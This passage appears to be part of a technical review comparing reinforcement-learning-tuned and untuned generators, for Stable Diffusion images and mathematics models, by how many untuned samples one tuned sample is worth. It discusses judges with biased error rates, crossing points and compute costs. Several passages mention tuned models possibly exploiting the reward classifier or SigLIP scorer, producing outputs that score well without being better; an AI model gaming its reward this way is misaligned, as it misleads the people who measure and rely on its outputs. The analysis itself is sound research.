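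These figures probably overstate the untuned model's performance slightly. One person judged the untuned images for each prompt in a row and stopped at the first correct one, so the untuned model had up to eight chances to benefit from a careless approval, while the tuned model had one. This part of the check also finished a day after its planned deadline, and Bhatnagar treats it as weaker evidence than the rest.

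The same split appeared when InternVL3.5 selected from sixteen images and people judged the result. In two separate checks, best-of-16 was 37 and 39 points behind the tuned model on prompts that specify a position, and about 2 points ahead on the others. Its largest lead was on prompts that ask for set numbers of two kinds of object, such as four handbags and four bowls, where it was right 36.7% of the time and the tuned model 18.3%. This may be because the tuned model's training prompts asked for a number of only one kind of object, but Bhatnagar did not test this.

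### Two judges with opposite errors

In the first check, people rated best-of-16 as 5.5 points behind the tuned model. The gap was about twice as large with the object detector, while the vision-language judge scored best-of-16 slightly ahead. Bhatnagar then ran a second check, in which people found a gap of 6.5 points. He fixed the plan for that check before sampling the images. The table, from the first check, shows why the three results differed.

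| | Best-of-16: correct images passed | Tuned model: correct images passed | Best-of-16: wrong images passed | Tuned model: wrong images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 78.9% | 89.7% | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Vision-language judge | 95.0% | 95.0% | 34.7% | 18.8% |

People rated 70.4% of the best-of-16 images correct. The vision-language judge passed 95.0% of those and 34.7% of the rest, or about 77% overall. It also passed about 77% of the tuned model's images, so its leniency toward wrong best-of-16 images hid the tuned model's entire lead in the human ratings. The detector missed more correct images from best-of-16 than from the tuned model, which nearly doubled the measured lead.

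The win-rate section's correction for judging errors assumed that a judge is equally accurate for both methods. That assumption fails here in both directions, so a judge that is accurate on random images can still rank the methods wrongly.

Most of the detector's unevenness came from prompts that mention colours. The detector identifies colours with the same classifier as the training reward, so the tuned model may have learned to produce colours that this classifier recognises easily. But when Bhatnagar replaced the classifier with one trained by other researchers, most of the unevenness remained in the first check and about half in the second, so the shared classifier explains only part of it.

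Using a different or larger vision-language judge did not fix the leniency either. Idefics3, an 8-billion-parameter model from another developer, passed 32.2% of the wrong best-of-16 images and 17.7% of the wrong tuned images. Qwen3-VL, with 32 billion parameters, passed 33.1% and 14.6%. Text trials in which one language model selects and another judges may have the same weakness.

### Prompts that only the tuned model solves

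An average exchange rate between untuned and tuned samples assumes that the untuned model will solve a prompt if it gets enough samples. Bhatnagar tested this by generating up to 128 images per prompt with each model and having a person check every prompt that only one model seemed to solve. Both models solved 362 of the 398 prompts, and neither solved 13. The tuned model alone solved 20, and the untuned model alone solved 3. After the labellers agreed on rules for disputed colours and counts, the last two figures were 20 and 5.

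The untuned model then generated 1,024 images for each of the 20 prompts and solved ten of them. That takes about half an hour of GPU time per prompt, compared with 1.75 seconds for one tuned image. Eight of the ten unsolved prompts combine a position with unusual colours. For each unsolved prompt, 1,024 failures suggest a success rate below about 0.3%, although the automatic judges may have missed a correct image, since people checked only the images the judges had passed.

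The theory of the ideal tuned policy instead predicts that no prompt would have an exchange rate much above six. If a correct image earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the exponentially tilted policy multiplies the odds of a correct image by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every prompt. Bhatnagar estimated that factor at about six. A prompt with a 1% success rate would then rise to 5.8%, which six untuned images would match. A prompt with a 50% success rate would rise to 86%, which three would match.

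In the experiment, the odds rose more on prompts where the untuned model was weak. Multiplying the odds by six on every prompt would give 61.5% correct images for the tuned model, 6.5 points below the actual figure, and simulations suggest that the estimation method accounts for only about 1.7 points of that gap. Flow-GRPO does not optimise exactly the objective in the theorem, and what it learns on one prompt can carry over to others. It also acts early in image generation, when the layout takes shape, which fits its large advantage on positions. On the prompts that gained most, it reaches half of its gain within the first 3.5 of 40 steps.

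### The same generator with equal samples

Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, also studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but had the tuned and untuned models generate the same number of images, up to 128 per prompt. Their main test was GenEval2, a harder, 800-prompt successor to GenEval. They used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to score how well each image satisfied its prompt, both for selecting images and for evaluating the results.

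| Average score on GenEval2 | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.180 | 0.337 | 0.498 | 0.568 | 0.685 |
| Flow-GRPO, public version | 0.235 | 0.373 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.666 |
| QUPO | 0.229 | 0.384 | 0.533 | 0.596 | 0.700 |

The curves of the untuned model and Flow-GRPO cross between 16 and 32 images. On the same test, the untuned model beats the score of a single Flow-GRPO image (0.235) with four images and probably matches it with two. The crossing point is therefore about ten times the number of untuned images that one Flow-GRPO image is worth.

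Wang and Ying explain the crossing with the weighting from the theory section, under which only the best images matter when n is large. Flow-GRPO improved typical images but made the best ones slightly worse. On the most complicated prompts, which combine nine or ten requirements, all four tuned models Wang and Ying tested were worse than the untuned model at n = 128.

The paper's own method, QUPO, trains for a mixture of best-of-k scores instead of the average score, as does the inference-aware training for text described earlier. It stayed ahead of the untuned model up to 128 images on GenEval2, but on a second test with 2,100 prompts, its lead at 128 images was only 0.002.

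In Bhatnagar's test, the curves did not cross. With a perfect selector, the tuned model's lead shrank from 26.8 points with one image to 11.8 with 32, and on the 156 hardest prompts it was still 14.1 points with 128 images. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference from the GenEval2 results. Bhatnagar's prompts use the wording the tuned model saw in training, whereas GenEval2's differ more from it.

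### Crossing points in mathematics

The best-known measurements of how many samples an untuned language model needs to overtake its tuned version come from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had tuned by GRPO, using a reward for correct final answers. Each solution could be up to 16,384 tokens long, and the study used an answer key both to select among samples and to grade the selected one. On every mathematics benchmark, the tuned model was ahead when each model had one sample, and the untuned model overtook it when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problems, the untuned 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples.

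*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* later cited these crossing points as 100 to 1,000 samples, which is higher than Yue and colleagues' own description. The exchange rate is lower than either figure because both describe crossing points. Yue and colleagues report one comparison that limits it directly. With six different reinforcement learning algorithms, the tuned model's accuracy with one sample was well below the untuned model's pass@256, so one tuned sample was worth fewer than 256 untuned samples in those tests.

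A model can match an answer key by lucky guessing. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the untuned model had at least one validly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the untuned model had one for 5 of its 6 clear cases, and the tuned model for 4 of its 6. Lucky guesses therefore can't account for most of the untuned model's successes, although the AIME sample is very small.

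Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more likely but doesn't add new ones, and can remove some. The evidence for removal is that the untuned model overtakes the tuned one when both are given enough samples, which could not happen if the tuned model kept a reasonable chance of solving everything the untuned model could.

Other results are less clear-cut. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared untuned and tuned models on science questions with up to 16 samples. The tuned models kept a wide lead for three generators with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the lead narrowed for one with 1.5 billion. Yue and colleagues usually found a crossing only above 16 samples, so the results are compatible. Bhatnagar also cites research in which longer training enabled models to solve new problems, and two later studies in which models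 tuned with reinforcement learning rarely solved problems that the untuned model had missed on every try. The position prompts suggest a similar answer for images. The untuned model could solve half of the 20 prompts, but too rarely for sampling to be a practical substitute.

### Extrapolating to a million samples

The highest estimate comes from *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, in which Qwen-2.5-7B learned to write programs that draw a described scene. GRPO tuning rewarded similarity between the description and the finished picture, as measured by SigLIP, an image-text model. The researchers plotted best-of-n scores for the model after 30, 120, 210, 300, 630 and 900 training steps. They fitted a straight line to each later version's lead over the 30-step version and calculated the n at which the lead would reach zero. The results ranged from 1 million to 100 million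 samples.

The figure is hard to interpret for three reasons. First, the comparison gives both models the same n, so the figure is the n at which their results cross, and the number of baseline samples needed to match one tuned sample could be far smaller. Second, the baseline had already trained for 30 steps. Third, SigLIP supplied the training reward, selected the best picture and scored it, so part of the tuned model's lead could come from pictures that score well with SigLIP without being better. This is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because the tuned model's average score on a separate test of colours, positions and counts, scored by a different model, rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100.

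The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the lead keeps shrinking by the same amount with each doubling of the number of samples. If the lead falls by 30% between one and 64 samples, which is six doublings, this assumption implies that it reaches zero after 20 doublings, or about a million samples. If the scores of both models are normally distributed instead, the same 30% fall implies that the lead reaches zero only after more than $10^{14}$ samples, because each further doubling adds less to the best score. Real similarity scores have a maximum, which could reduce the number of samples needed.

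The extrapolation does support the weaker conclusion that the curves are far from crossing at a practical n. The untuned Qwen model was very bad at this task, while many of Yue and colleagues' models could already solve the mathematics problems on some attempts. When good responses are very rare, finding one takes many samples, as with the position prompts for images.

### Checkable tasks and human preferences

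Developers can use the same algorithms for these tasks as for preference alignment, and tuning reduces the variety of samples in both. By a measure that counts clearly different images, Bhatnagar's tuned model produced about 3.1 in every 32, compared with 4.3 for the untuned model. In both cases, the number of base samples one tuned sample is worth should also depend on how many prompts are beyond the untuned model's usual ability, so a figure from one set of prompts may not apply to another.

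The main difference is the selector. Pass@k selects with an answer key, which makes no mistakes, so more samples can only help and overoptimisation cannot occur. A reward model for human preferences does make mistakes, and in the trial by Dubois and colleagues best-of-1,024 did no better with human judges than best-of-16. Pass@k therefore underestimates how many samples a real selector needs, as it did for images. A developer serving users has no answer key, even in mathematics. Code comes closer to having one, because a program can run the user's tests.

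Preference alignment also usually starts from a reference policy that has already learned from human-written responses, whereas Yue and colleagues' mathematics models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Both versions received the same prompt without worked examples, and the untuned models often gave badly formatted or meaningless responses. Part of the benefit of tuning was therefore learning to answer properly, which a reference policy can already do, so one tuned sample would be worth more base samples than in preference alignment.

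Of these measurements, only Wang and Ying's uses preference scores. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward, then selected and judged images for a different set of prompts with HPSv2, another model of human preferences. The tuned models' lead stayed about the same up to 128 images, whereas on GenEval2 it disappeared. This suggests that crossing points from checkable tasks may not carry over to preferences. But Bhatnagar's results show how much using the same model to select and judge can distort a comparison, so a test with human judges could give a different result.

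Equal numbers of samples do not mean equal compute. Bhatnagar measured the total GPU time for generation, selection and training, but for images, where selection takes almost no GPU time. Studies of text have been less complete. Faria and Smith counted the FLOPs for generating text with QAlign and with a DPO policy, but left out scoring and training. Nakano and colleagues compared combinations of model size and n at equal compute, but only for best-of-n. Yue and colleagues counted samples rather than compute.

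For text, an exchange rate of 8 can mean more or less than 8 times the compute, depending on the selector. In the running example, if the selector is a reward model as large as the generator, best-of-8 takes 13 times the compute of one tuned response. If it is a checker that takes negligible compute, such as a short set of unit tests, best-of-8 takes only about 5 times, because the model processes the prompt once for all eight responses. At 128 samples, within the range where Yue and colleagues found crossings, the multiples are 205 and 77.
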